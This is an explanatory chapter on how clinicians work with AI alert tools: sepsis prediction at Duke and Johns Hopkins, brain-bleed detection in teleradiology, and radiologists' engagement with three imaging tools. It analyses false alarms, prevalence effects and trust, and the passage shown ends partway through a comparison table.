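A nurse who phones a senior doctor to suggest a diagnosis reverses the usual chain of command. Hao reports that one nurse recalled thinking, "Are you kidding me?" The nurses worked in the cardiac intensive care unit and mostly did not know the doctors they were calling. Some doctors asked who the nurses were and whether the call was about lawsuits. These doctors feared that if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis, the call could be used against them in court.

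The nurses found their own ways to make the calls go better. They grouped patients from the same part of the department into one call, avoided shift changes and asked whether it was a good time to talk. Before calling, they also opened the patient's full record, which the designers had not asked them to do, so that they could show they knew the case by mentioning the cough or the antibiotics already given. Hao writes that they settled on one call a day. The nurses' accounts in Sandhu and colleagues don't say this, and a single daily call would make little sense for a tool with hourly scores and a six-hour treatment deadline.

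The nurses were also careful not to argue with doctors. One nurse said that if the doctors were not worried about sepsis she accepted it, because they knew the patient and she was looking at a screen. Deferring kept relations good and respected the limits of her role. But when a doctor wrongly dismissed a correct alert, the patient had little protection beyond the nurse's option to keep watching them.

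### A score that nobody could explain

Doctors sometimes asked the nurse why the tool had flagged a patient who did not look septic. She could not tell them, because Sepsis Watch shows no reasons for its scores. The designers had decided against adding any, arguing that experts disagree about what counts as sepsis and that doctors already rely on laboratory tests without knowing exactly how the tests work.

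Sendak and colleagues conclude that a clinical decision needs an explanation even though a model's output may not, and that connecting the output to the decision takes a lot of work. At Duke, the nurse did much of this work by looking through the record for evidence that would justify a call.

This is risky because the reasons the nurse finds are not the basis for the model's score. Most emergency patients have something abnormal in their records, so a nurse who looks for signs of infection to explain a red card will often find some. The doctor then hears a plausible case for a false alarm. The nurse may also find a harmless explanation for the score. The interviews do not show which happened more often.

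Doctors formed their own theories about the model. One was convinced that it gave great weight to blood cultures, because a call seemed to come about an hour after every order for them. That timing fits the model's hourly scoring. If the doctor was right, Sepsis Watch had the same fault as the first Epic model, and the hospital could have checked for it the way Michigan did.

Another physician noticed that many false alarms were for flare-ups of chronic lung disease. A tool that keeps making the same mistake about one kind of case is biased in one of the two senses given earlier. A clinician can spot this kind of bias because she has the patient in front of her and knows the real diagnosis within hours. Neither the Duke nor the Johns Hopkins interviews describe anyone noticing that a tool did worse for one group of patients.

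### The same tool from upstairs and downstairs

The nurses thought Sepsis Watch was accurate and the doctors were less sure, partly because the two groups saw different cases. Patients the app had flagged in the emergency department later turned up in the nurses' intensive care unit, which was good evidence that the tool worked. The project team also sent the nurses figures on its success.

Doctors downstairs got calls about patients they were already treating or who turned out not to have sepsis. One remembered at least two patients who had gone to intensive care without a call. A call helped only if it came after the doctor had examined the patient but before she had thought of sepsis or finished ordering treatment, and calls seldom came at that time. Several doctors asked for feedback on cases they had missed and the tool had caught, because they couldn't otherwise see those successes.

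The contrast may partly reflect who participated. Three of the eight nurses had helped develop Sepsis Watch, compared with one of the seven doctors. Leaders of the two groups invited the participants, and several of the researchers were listed as inventors of the model.

Some doctors said that even when they did not believe a score, they watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner. Another described half expecting the phone to ring and thinking about sepsis more as a result. In Lee and See's terms, these doctors relied on the tool more than they trusted it. A hospital that only counted how often doctors agreed with an alert would miss this effect and the cost of any unnecessary tests.

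### What the managers did

Elish's *The Stakes of Uncertainty* contains one of the few direct observations of how middle managers respond to such a tool. Before the launch, the Duke team found that hospital administrators wanted statistics, whereas middle managers and frontline clinicians were more easily persuaded by individual cases. A story about one patient lets a clinician recognise a mistake she might have made. It can also mislead her, because she can't tell from one dramatic rescue how many false alarms came with it.

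The team provided both kinds of evidence. During the six-month pilot, a governance committee met monthly with leaders from emergency nursing, emergency medicine, hospital medicine and information technology. It reviewed individual cases in which diagnosis or treatment had failed, heard complaints from frontline staff and changed the workflow. In the first weeks many doctors did not know what the calls were about, so the department's medical and nursing directors explained the programme again. Head nurses held pizza parties to win over their staff.

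The project team also wrote a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, designed like a drug label. In it, they warned against using the model in intensive care without further testing, and told users to stop using it if clinical staff raised concerns or its performance got worse. Staff concerns were therefore a formal reason to stop using the model from the start, which may have made nurses more willing to report theirs.

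Managers and doctors still disagreed about whether the emergency department needed the tool. Royer (2020), summarizing the Duke ethnography, reports that managers saw the department as the main place to catch sepsis, while its doctors did not consider sepsis a priority there and felt that the tool limited their discretion. By contrast, one physician told Sandhu and colleagues that emergency doctors think about sepsis all the time. But this physician also thought the tool belonged elsewhere, and the physician's colleagues suggested that trainees or smaller hospitals use it.

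### Repair work and who paid for it

Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins followed the project for two years and wrote the ethnography, *Repairing Innovation* (2020), for the research institute Data & Society. They argue that a new tool breaks social arrangements, such as a chain of command or the usual route for information, and that people have to mend these before the tool can work. They call this mending "repair work". *Sepsis Watch in Practice*, a Data & Society article circulated by McNealy (2020), adds that repair creates new practices rather than restoring the old arrangement.

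By this account, the rapid response nurses did most of the repairs. Data & Society describes how they used what they knew of the doctors' schedules, asked how the doctors were to judge their mood, and drew on clinical knowledge to make the call useful to the doctors. Some of this is emotional labour, meaning that nurses have to manage their own tone and the doctors' irritation as part of the job. Elish and Watkins say this work is often hidden and undervalued. A hospital that budgets for software and analysts but not for the nurses' hours will underestimate what the tool costs.

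The nurses also told Sandhu and colleagues that they were proud of the new role and enjoyed its detective side. One preferred it to turning and cleaning patients on the unit, and another thought that only nurses who wanted the job should get it. The calls also burdened doctors. Every call interrupted them, and because only attending physicians were called, they had to find the trainee and the bedside nurse to pass the message on.

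It is hard to tell how much the arrangement helped patients. DIHI reports that during the pilot the hospital completed the treatment steps due within three hours about twice as often as in the two years before. This is a before-and-after comparison by the tool's own developers, and it measures treatment rather than survival. Managers told Elish and Watkins that care had improved dramatically, but the researchers wondered whether the calls had improved it simply by keeping sepsis on doctors' minds. One way to test this would be to have nurses make the same calls using a much simpler score and see whether treatment improved as much.

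### An alert that waits for evidence

The Johns Hopkins tool is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at a 285-bed community hospital between October 2018 and April 2019. All had used TREWS for at least six months. TREWS went live in the emergency department in November 2017 and in the inpatient units in March 2018.

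TREWS replaced a rule-based pop-up that fired when a patient met two general criteria for inflammation and one for organ dysfunction. Similar rules at other hospitals were right for fewer than 20% of the patients they flagged. One physician complained that the old alert prompted for another lactate test every time someone opened the chart, even for a patient without sepsis. All the clinicians preferred TREWS, perhaps partly because the alert it replaced was so poor.

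When TREWS raises an alert, the doctor opens a page in the patient's record and confirms sepsis, dismisses the alert or pauses it until more information is available. The page lists the measurements behind the score and stars the most important ones. The software chooses these by replacing each value in turn with the population average and recalculating the risk. For example, if a patient's predicted risk fell from 40% to 15% with an average lactate value, lactate would probably get a star.

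The developers could have had the tool alert doctors earlier, but clinicians and the hospital's quality and safety team advised against it. The tool therefore waits until the patient shows a sign of organ dysfunction. Doctors get less warning, but they can check the alert at the bedside. Duke's doctors had the opposite problem of getting calls about patients whose vital signs were still stable.

Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 patient encounters. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, and for 73% within three hours. Henry and colleagues note that with most other systems, either users respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts or the hospital needs dedicated staff, as Duke did.

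Clinicians kept responding to the alerts even though they confirmed sepsis in only 38% of those they evaluated, so a tool apparently does not have to be right most of the time to hold doctors' attention. But the 38% measures how often clinicians agreed with the alert, and seeing an alert may make a doctor more likely to diagnose sepsis, so the figure is not directly comparable with Duke's PPV of 20%.

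### Trust without understanding

Few of the Johns Hopkins clinicians could say how TREWS differed from the old alert. Many thought it simply took more measurements into account. Some believed it checked whether values had crossed fixed limits, when it had learned combinations of risk factors from past patients. Their limited understanding did not bother them, and one physician said it was enough to know that the tool used machine learning and mined data. Clinicians rarely had time to explore its more advanced features, including information about which measurements mattered most.

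Clinicians came to trust the alert mainly by using it on different kinds of patients. They also considered recommendations from colleagues and department heads, and the results of outside studies. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study were similar to those in their own practice, which is a good question to ask about any biased tool. Clinicians could ask the developers questions at training sessions and have the alert's sensitivity adjusted for their unit.

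Some doctors at Duke wanted to know why the model had flagged a patient. This difference from Johns Hopkins probably has more to do with the alerts than with the doctors. A Johns Hopkins doctor could examine a patient who already had a failing organ. A Duke doctor heard from a stranger on the phone that a stable patient might soon become septic, and needed an explanation more because there was nothing else to check.

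Trust of this kind can still be badly calibrated. A department head's recommendation may keep a whole ward using a tool after it has stopped working well, and a doctor who thinks TREWS checks fixed limits may expect it to catch every patient who crosses them. Henry and colleagues' study measured what clinicians thought of the tool, so it cannot show whether they trusted the right alerts.

The clinicians worried that others would follow the tool and stop examining patients, and that their skills would decline. Several feared that regulators would use such systems to standardise care, forcing doctors to give patients treatment they did not need. When asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, they suggested evidence from a clinical trial, or the experience of dismissing an alert for a patient who later turned out to have sepsis.

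The findings come from 20 people at one hospital who agreed to be interviewed. One of the study's listed affiliations is Bayesian Health, the company that ran the deployment. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that such a positive reception may be unusual.

### Fewer deaths after a quick response

The best-known result for TREWS comes from a separate five-hospital study, Adams and colleagues' *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (2022). Among patients with sepsis, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when no one did. That would be a large benefit if the quick response caused it.

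But the hospitals did not assign patients to quick or slow responses at random, so a gap like this can arise even if speed makes no difference. Suppose that, however quickly anyone responds, 12% of 1,000 patients with obvious sepsis die, as do 20% of 1,000 patients with puzzling symptoms. Suppose also that doctors confirm 80% of the obvious cases within three hours but only 40% of the puzzling ones.

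| | Confirmed within three hours | Not confirmed within three hours |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious cases | 800 | 200 |
| Puzzling cases | 400 | 600 |
| Deaths | 176 | 144 |
| Mortality | 14.7% | 18.0% |

The difference is 3.3 points, and none of it comes from the speed of the response. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, which removes this problem as far as the records capture it. Records don't show well how puzzling a patient looked or how busy the department was that night. But if doctors responded first to the patients who looked closest to death, the true benefit would be larger than 3.3 points.

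The study also compares two groups of patients who all had an alert, so at most it can show that a quick response is better than a slow one. Researchers would need a randomised comparison, like the one suggested earlier for sepsis alerts in general, to learn whether installing TREWS saves lives.

### Who learns from the false alarms

At Duke, a few nurses dealt with all the alerts, so each saw enough cases to learn which red cards were usually wrong and how a particular doctor liked to hear about them. Each doctor got only some of the calls. Trainees got none and heard about the tool second-hand. At Johns Hopkins, all the doctors had to sort out their own false alarms, which took more of their time but taught them all something about the tool.

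This affects what a hospital loses when people leave. If two or three experienced nurses left Duke's small team, much of its practical knowledge could go with them. The hospital had some protection, because two of the nurses had given feedback on its training materials, the app got more room for written comments, and monthly case reviews passed lessons on to the department. Losing one Johns Hopkins doctor would matter less, but her replacement would have to start again, with colleagues' opinions as a guide. The Australian interviews on alert fatigue showed that newcomers can also pick up contempt for alerts from colleagues.

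This is all inference, because the interviews took place too early to capture staff turnover. The Duke interviews ended less than six months after the launch, and the Johns Hopkins interviews about a year and a half after TREWS first went live. They show how clinicians get used to a new tool but provide little evidence of what happens once everyone who remembers its introduction has left.

Introducing a tool at other hospitals raises the same difficulty. After the pilot ended in May 2019, Duke introduced Sepsis Watch at two more Duke hospitals and adapted the workflow to each. Medical Xpress (2022) reported that Bayesian Health was working with the electronic health record companies Epic and Cerner to make TREWS available elsewhere. A hospital that buys such a tool gets the model, but it has to find its own nurses to make the calls and may have no developers nearby to answer questions.

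Later hospitals have also placed nurses between the alert and the physician, but without making this a separate job. A tool at the University of California San Diego notifies nursing staff through the patient record, and they review the case with the physician, according to Medical Xpress (2024). This avoids the call from a stranger, but the nurse has to fit the alert in among her other patients and may not be free to question it. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case at a Nevada hospital where the alert reached a nurse as an instruction from his superior. A sepsis flag had prompted the charge nurse, who runs the shift, to tell him to take an elderly patient to a room immediately.

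## False alarms for a rare emergency: brain-haemorrhage detection in teleradiology

False alarms should burden radiologists less than they burdened the nurses who dealt with sepsis alerts, because a radiologist can check the AI's mark on a scan immediately. Teleradiology is a good test of this idea because teleradiologists read scans remotely for many hospitals and have to work through long lists quickly.

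One of their most urgent tasks is to find intracranial haemorrhage, or bleeding inside the skull, on computed tomography (CT) scans of the head. Patients with a bleed need treatment fast, but most people scanned don't have one. Several companies sell tools that analyse each scan as it arrives and flag suspected bleeding. A flag can move the scan up the radiologist's worklist so that she reads it sooner. It can also come with an overlay, an extra image that marks the suspected blood.

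### Four false flags for each true one

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a national teleradiology programme that uses CINA, a brain-haemorrhage detection tool made by Avicenna.ai. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) compared the tool's output with the radiologists' reports on 61,704 scans from January 2023 to February 2024. The tool returned an error for 3,383 of the scans (Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues, 2024, *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)*).

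Of the remaining 58,321 scans, 1,576 (2.7%) showed a bleed. The tool flagged 1,192 of these and missed 384, a sensitivity of 75.6%. It also flagged 4,464 scans without a bleed, so although its specificity was 92.1%, only 21% of its flags were correct (the PPV).

The radiologists took just under nine minutes per scan on average, so reading 50 head scans would take about seven and a half hours. In a shift of that length, the tool would raise one correct flag and four false ones. It would miss a bleed about once every three shifts.

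Scans with a false flag took 9 minutes 40 seconds to read on average, about a minute longer than unflagged scans without a bleed. The flag may not have caused all of the delay, since movement or earlier surgery can set off a false flag and also make a scan harder to read. Even if it did, four false flags in a shift would add about four minutes of reading, which is too little to explain on its own why so many radiologists disliked the tool.

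### What the radiologists thought of it

For *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026) surveyed radiologists who used the AI tool CINA in their routine work. Sixty-five answered, 23 of them neuroradiologists, who specialise in the brain and nervous system. The survey took place before 25 January 2026, when Del Gaizo (2026) submitted an earlier version of the paper. The paper gives no response rate, and radiologists annoyed by the tool may have been more likely to take part.

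| Statement (shortened) | All who agreed | Neuroradiologists | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool correctly identifies most bleeds | 32% | 35% | 31% |
| False positives are infrequent enough to be acceptable | 18% | 17% | 19% |
| It rarely misses clinically important bleeds | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| I trust it when it agrees with me | 51% | 48% | 52% |
| I trust it when it conflicts with my first impression | 3% | 0% | 5% |
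| It has reduced my reading time | 11% | 4% | 14% |
| Time spent on false positives outweighs the benefits | 34% | 52% | 24% |
| I scrutinise a scan less if the tool labels it negative | 6% | 0% | 10% |
| It makes me less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift | 35% | 30% | 38% |
| Frequent false positives make me second-guess myself | 31% | 17% | 38% |
| It has improved the quality of care | 20% | 17% | 21% |
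| I feel legally vulnerable if I override it | 32% | 26% | 36% |
| It fits smoothly into our workflow | 49% | 57% | 45% |
| I would recommend keeping it | 29% | 22% | 33% |
| I would like more feedback or training | 20% | 13% | 24% |

Some of these opinions match the measurements. Few radiologists found the number of false positives acceptable, and nearly four in five flags were wrong. Few thought the tool saved them time, and the reading times showed no evidence that it did.

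But only a third agreed that the tool identifies most bleeds, although it had flagged three-quarters of them. Some may have been thinking of the flags they saw, most of which were incorrect. The published figures also combine neutral answers with disagreement, so others may have been unsure. For the same reason, although 34% thought that false positives outweighed the benefits, the rest did not necessarily find the tool worthwhile.

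Neuroradiologists were more likely to hold that view. This was the only comparison between the two groups that the researchers had planned as their main test, and the other differences could easily be due to chance. Six percent of respondents admitted to reading negative scans less carefully, and the true share is probably at least that high, since people are reluctant to report their own carelessness.

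In written comments, 22 radiologists complained about false positives and seven about results that arrived late or not at all. A late result can contradict a report the radiologist has already signed, and one radiologist feared that the tool "could potentially 'frame' me". Thirteen saw little value in the tool or wanted to get rid of it, while four praised it.

### The accuracy paradox

Del Gaizo and colleagues attribute part of the discontent to the accuracy paradox, in which users see a tool as inaccurate although it performs as advertised. *Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting* (Scaringi, McTaggart and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this paradox with a tool that looked for blockages in the brain's large arteries. One hospital tried it on 48 emergency patients in September 2021. The tool found both patients who had a blockage, and its specificity was 92%, but two-thirds of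 its flags were false. The radiologists thought it was inaccurate, and the hospital removed it.

The manufacturer had reported a PPV of 95% to 98%, but the PPV at the hospital was 33%. In the manufacturer's tests, 45% to 62% of patients had a blockage, compared with only 4% at the hospital. At the manufacturer's prevalence, the hospital's sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 91% to 95%, so the rarity of blockages at the hospital explains nearly all of the gap.

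Scaringi and colleagues attribute the radiologists' reaction to a cognitive bias, which seems too harsh because the radiologists had correctly noticed that most flags were wrong. They would have been mistaken only if they had concluded that the software was faulty. Accuracy, the share of all scans that a tool classifies correctly, is a poor guide when a condition is rare. The VA's tool was 91.7% accurate, but a tool that never flagged anything would have been 97.3% accurate.

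Scaringi and colleagues recommend showing radiologists figures based on a prevalence similar to that in their own practice. This would prevent disappointment but would not reduce the number of false flags.

### The same task in other hospitals

Recent European studies show how much the number of false flags varies. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,315 scans that a British teleradiology company had read for 44 hospitals. Several of its authors work for Qure.ai, which makes the software. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool from the company Aidoc on 2,153 emergency scans in Geneva without showing radiologists the results. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi,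 Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested Aidoc's tool and two unnamed competitors on 3,902 emergency scans taken in Stockholm in 2022.

| | VA | UK | Geneva (Aidoc) | Stockholm (Aidoc) | Stockholm (tool A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans with a bleed | 2.7% | 8.5% | 15.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Sensitivity | 76% | 86% | 84% | 90% | 61% |
| Specificity | 92.1% | 94.3% | 94.4% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| PPV | 21% | 58% | 73% | 80% | 51% |
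| False flags per true flag | 3.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

If the VA's tool had the sensitivity and specificity of the British one, its PPV would still be only 29%, so most of the difference between the two services comes from how rare bleeds are among the VA's patients. But with the sensitivity and specificity of Aidoc's tool in Stockholm, its PPV would be 71%, so rarity does not fully explain the VA's low PPV.

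A VA manager might not get 71%, though, because the Stockholm researchers excluded patients with tumours or a recent head scan, which probably removed some common causes of false flags. With Aidoc's figures from Geneva, the VA's PPV would again be 29%.

Prevalence also varies within one radiologist's shift. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* found bleeds in 38.4% of patients with major trauma and 9.6% of those with minor trauma. At these rates, the VA's tool would have a PPV of 86% for major trauma and 50% for minor trauma. A radiologist who reads the reason for the scan can therefore judge a flag's reliability better than one who knows only the average.

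### Learning the usual mistakes

Fresh blood looks bright on a CT scan, but so do calcium deposits and some tumours. In the British audit, movement during the scan caused 21 of the 69 false flags, dense tumours 15, calcified structures 14 and large veins 10. The most common cause in Geneva, behind 35 of 101 false flags, was thickening of the falx or the tentorium, two folds of membrane that separate parts of the brain. The VA's list of causes also includes earlier surgery.

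Users learn what tends to cause false alarms. The radiologists in the VA survey blamed them on calcium near the falx, movement, and artefacts (false bright spots or streaks) near the skull, which fits the measured causes. They had noticed a bias in the tool, much as one Duke physician did with flare-ups of lung disease.

The evidence for bias against groups of patients is weak. Pettet and colleagues found no link between errors and age or sex. In Geneva, the tool detected 79% of bleeds in patients aged 70 or over and 88% in those under 50, but this difference could be due to chance.

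What radiologists learn about one tool may not apply to another. In Stockholm, tool A put 85 of its 110 false marks on the falx or the large veins nearby, while the second tool put only seven of its 98 there. Experts could find nothing on the scans to explain 17 of the second tool's marks. When a hospital changes vendors, some of its radiologists' experience becomes useless, and a software update might have the same effect.

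Once a radiologist knows what a tool tends to flag wrongly, she can dismiss a mark on a calcified falx at a glance and spend her time on less familiar marks. Järlevi and colleagues write that human readers could often dismiss the false flags easily. But a few VA radiologists reported that false flags led to extra consultations.

This account of learning is plausible, but none of these studies followed individual radiologists as they gained experience. The VA could test it with its own records by checking whether the extra minute spent on falsely flagged scans shrank over the 14 months.

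### When a real bleed looks like a false flag

Thin bleeds can be hard to see along the falx and tentorium, where the tool in Geneva most often raised false flags. Of the 53 bleeds the tool missed, 19 were fresh bleeds 2 to 5 mm thick, mainly in these places. The trainee radiologists missed 12 bleeds, including two thin ones along the tentorium. A radiologist who has learned to ignore flags in these places may therefore dismiss a correct one for a bleed she has overlooked.

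The British auditors rated only two of the tool's 96 correct flags as good catches of subtle bleeds. One was a bleed in a cavity left by surgery, on a scan blurred by movement. An experienced user would have had good reason to dismiss that flag, because movement was the most common cause of false flags and the tool comes with a warning about surgical defects. Some VA radiologists complained that their tool mainly found obvious bleeds. Flags for obvious bleeds raise the PPV without giving the radiologist new information.

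As with ignored sepsis alerts, a wrongly dismissed flag may appear in the statistics as a false positive. The VA's 4,464 false flags could include some that were correct, although *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* reports that two senior radiologists cross-checked the tool's output.

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes one possible remedy, a monitoring system that runs alongside a commercial tool and grades how much confidence each result deserves. The researchers tested it on 2,919 scans. The system could help a radiologist decide which flags need a closer look, unless it makes the same mistakes about the falx as the tool.

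### Reading the right scan first

False flags do much less harm in a worklist. Suppose 20 scans are waiting and the tool flags two, about the same rate as at the VA. If one of the two shows a bleed, the radiologist reads it first or second. If she read the scans in order of arrival, she would read about ten others before it on average. The false flag delays the other patients by one reading. If the tool misses a bleed, that scan waits behind at most two extra scans.

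Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of a computed tomography-based artificial intelligence software on radiologists' workflow*, observed this at a Korean hospital in the winter of 2023–24. After the tool's scores were added to the worklist, the median position of a bleed in the day's reading order moved up from 7.25 to 1.5. The average time from scan to report fell from 1,452 to 870 minutes for scans with a bleed, but it also fell from 2,084 to 1,184 minutes for scans without one, which reordering alone can't explain. The hospital also had fewer scans to read after the scores were added, so the change in reading order is better evidence of the tool's effect than the faster reports.

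*Real-World Impact of an AI-Driven Teleradiology Workflow for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* compared June 2020 with June 2021, before and after a teleradiology network introduced an AI tool. Reports came 27 minutes sooner on average with the tool in place. Radiologists also began to assess scans with a bleed 31 minutes sooner, but this difference could have been due to chance.

A larger study, *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, found no benefit, with reports on bleeds taking 147 minutes without the tool and 150 minutes with it. A tool may save little time if radiologists already read urgent scans promptly or do not follow the order the tool sets. Some VA radiologists wanted flagged scans to go to the front of the queue, so their programme may not have been getting the full benefit of its tool.

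### Bleeds that a radiologist would have missed

Radiologists also miss bleeds, which is the other reason to keep such a tool. In Stockholm, the first radiologist to read each scan, usually a trainee, missed 24 of 176 bleeds. Aidoc's tool flagged 17 of these, along with 39 scans that showed no bleed. So when it flagged a scan the first reader had called normal, it was right at least 30% of the time. The second unnamed tool flagged only three of the missed bleeds and 94 scans without one, so it was right about 3% of the time.

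Hardly any VA radiologists trusted their tool when it disagreed with them. That distrust would be sensible with the second unnamed tool but harmful with Aidoc's. However, even a 3% chance of a bleed may justify spending another minute on the scan, and a radiologist can look again without trusting the flag.

Järlevi and colleagues calculate that the first reader and Aidoc's tool would together find 96.0% of bleeds, about as many as the second radiologist, who found 95.5%. They assume that the reader accepts every correct flag and dismisses every false one. The VA survey casts doubt on the first assumption. The larger study of report times casts doubt on the second, because radiologists' specificity fell from 99.8% without the tool to 99.3% with it, or about five more false diagnoses per 1,000 patients without a bleed.

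The tool is probably most useful at night. In *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies*, a study of 4,946 scans from 18 hospitals in 2020, Aidoc's software found 29 bleeds that were missing from the radiologists' reports. About 85% of all the bleeds that the reports missed occurred outside regular working hours. In Stockholm, a second radiologist checks every scan, but this can take a few days, so a correct flag at night could bring treatment forward by that long.

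## Radiologists who question the tool and radiologists who ignore it: three departments of one US hospital

The VA survey recorded what radiologists thought of their tool, but not what they did right after it disagreed with them. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) describe such moments in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, a study of a large US teaching hospital they call Urbanside. Over ten months from January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours watching 40 radiologists in three departments, took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews. Urbanside's radiologists teach students and junior doctors, so they often explained their reasoning aloud.

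The chest radiologists had a tool for finding lung nodules, small growths that are sometimes cancer. The breast radiologists had one that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and the children's radiologists had one that estimated bone age, the maturity of a child's skeleton. All three tools used neural networks, had good published results and gave no reasons for their output. In every department, radiologists formed their own opinions before looking at the tool's result, which usually differed from theirs. Only the chest radiologists regularly used the tool's result.

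### Lung nodules: back to the scan

A CT scan of the chest can show hundreds of small white circles that are normal tissue or bone. The radiologist scrolls through the scan in 5 mm slices and then again in 1 mm slices. A white spot that continues from slice to slice is probably a blood vessel, while one that stops abruptly is probably a nodule. Ribs hide parts of the lung, and some patients do not breathe in deeply enough for a clear image, so radiologists worried a lot about missing something.

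The tool circled suspected nodules. It sometimes left out a nodule the radiologist had found, and more often it circled places she had not marked. The chest radiologists responded with what Lebovitz and colleagues call "AI interrogation practices", the things experts do to relate their own judgement to the tool's.

A radiologist, Dr. T, finished reading a scan, opened the tool's results and found three marks in places he had not flagged. He went back to the scan and examined each one. Radiologists in this department did this by zooming in on the mark, scrolling through the neighbouring slices, and changing the contrast to judge the spot's size, shape and density. They also looked at older scans to see whether the spot had changed. Dr. T tried to understand what the tool had found and how it fitted with his own reading, then rejected one mark and added the other two to his findings.

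"Interrogation" is a slightly misleading name, because the radiologist cannot find out from the tool why it marked a spot. But she can usually tell from the scan whether the mark is right, which the Duke nurses often could not do with a sepsis alert.

Rejecting a mark could also be useful. Dr. F rejected two after recognising them as bits of bone that can look like nodules, and he was more confident in his report afterwards. He also saw an example of the tool's typical errors, much as the VA's radiologists did with calcium near the falx.

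Chest radiologists came to depend on these checks. When a technical fault stopped the results from loading one afternoon, Dr. V messaged the technician, then phoned, and read another case while she waited. In the end she scrolled through the scan several more times and reluctantly wrote her report without the tool.

An earlier paper from the same fieldwork, *Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence* (Lebovitz, 2019), reported that chest radiologists, like breast radiologists, assessed the marks quickly and rarely changed their diagnosis. This differs from the 2022 paper partly because the 2022 paper counts a radiologist as engaged if she examines a mark properly and then overrules it, which leaves her diagnosis unchanged. But the 2022 paper also states that chest radiologists regularly changed their minds, which contradicts the earlier paper. The 2022 paper is probably the better guide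 because it draws on about twice as many cases. Neither paper counts how often chest radiologists changed a diagnosis.

### Breast cancer: a glance and a dismissal

On a typical day, each breast radiologist assessed more than 100 patients and spent an average of less than three minutes on each. They had to find faint abnormalities in the breast tissue and then judge whether each was likely to be cancer. They found the second task harder and often disagreed with one another about it.

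The tool put a star on a suspected mass, a triangle on suspicious calcifications (specks of calcium) and a plus sign where it found both. Most of its extra marks were on tissue the radiologist had already judged normal. Dr. C could not see why it marked some calcifications but not others that looked identical to her. Radiologists usually glanced at the marks, called them false positives and moved on. They also did not cancel a biopsy when the tool failed to mark an area that worried them.

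Some radiologists saw a limited use for the tool. Dr. B said it detected tiny calcifications better than she could, but also marked plenty that did not matter. Another radiologist told Lebovitz that if she followed up everything the tool marked, her specificity would be "down in the basement".

The department had used the tool for several years, and the vendor had updated it many times. But Lebovitz found that radiologists had formed an opinion of it early and no longer questioned how well it worked. One senior radiologist admitted to skipping it when rushed. Radiologists could therefore fail to notice when a new version is better, which is also a risk with the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model.

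Lebovitz and colleagues call this pattern "unengaged augmentation", in which staff open the tool's results but ignore them or accept them without much thought. They call what the chest radiologists did "engaged augmentation". They also say that so many US breast centres own such tools partly because the government required insurers in 2003 to pay for their use. A hospital that is paid for using the tool has less reason to ask whether its radiologists find it helpful.

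### Bone age: an answer already in the report

Doctors who are considering growth hormone for a child want to know whether the child's bones are developing normally. The radiologist compares an X-ray of the hand with an atlas of standard images for different ages, mostly one year apart, and picks the closest match. She then looks up whether the age for that image falls within the normal range for the child. The pediatric radiologists at Urbanside thought the task was easy and had looked forward to the tool, which arrived in 2018.

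The software entered its estimate in the report before the radiologist opened the case, though she made her own estimate before considering it. The two estimates roughly agreed in about a third of cases. In the rest, radiologists doubted both the tool and themselves. Dr. D wondered whether she did not know how to read bone ages. Others tried to guess which bones the tool was using, and nobody understood how it could produce an age such as 11 years 8 months when the atlas has no image for that age.

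Dr. D estimated one boy's bone age at between eight and nine, while the tool put it close to ten. She checked the X-ray and the atlas again, found nothing new and kept her estimate. Software was available that highlighted the parts of the X-ray the tool based each result on, but Urbanside had not installed it.

Lebovitz found that radiologists changed the tool's answer in more than 68% of cases, even though automation bias might have seemed likely because the answer was already in the report and accepting it took no effort. The changes ranged from one month to two and a half years. The radiologists agreed with the tool in only about a third of cases, so they must have changed nearly every answer they disagreed with. They did not always go back to their original estimate, and one radiologist said she sometimes moved hers closer to the tool's.

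Many of these disagreements probably made no difference to the child. In one case the radiologist's estimate was 19 years and the tool's was 17 years 4 months, and both counted as normal. In published tests, the tool's results matched radiologists' judgments more than 95% of the time on whether a child's bone age was normal. If that was also true at Urbanside, radiologists spent much of their extra time on differences that could not affect treatment.

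The tool also influenced radiologists in a way nobody had checked. One reported a bone age of 13 years 4 months and, when Lebovitz asked why, said she had probably been including months since the tool arrived. The months make the estimate look more precise, but a colleague pointed out that the standard deviation was 28 months.

"Unengaged" therefore describes the breast radiologists better than the pediatric radiologists. Dr. D stopped, doubted herself and looked again, rather than glancing at the result and dismissing it. She was willing to question the result but had little basis for doing so.

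### Why only the chest department

Lebovitz and colleagues did not find that attitudes to AI differed between the departments. They suggest three other explanations, which they leave for future research to test. Radiologists may be more willing to examine a tool's results if the tool reduces their uncertainty, if they have time, and if their images and other technology give them enough to work with.

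| | Lung nodules | Breast cancer | Bone age |
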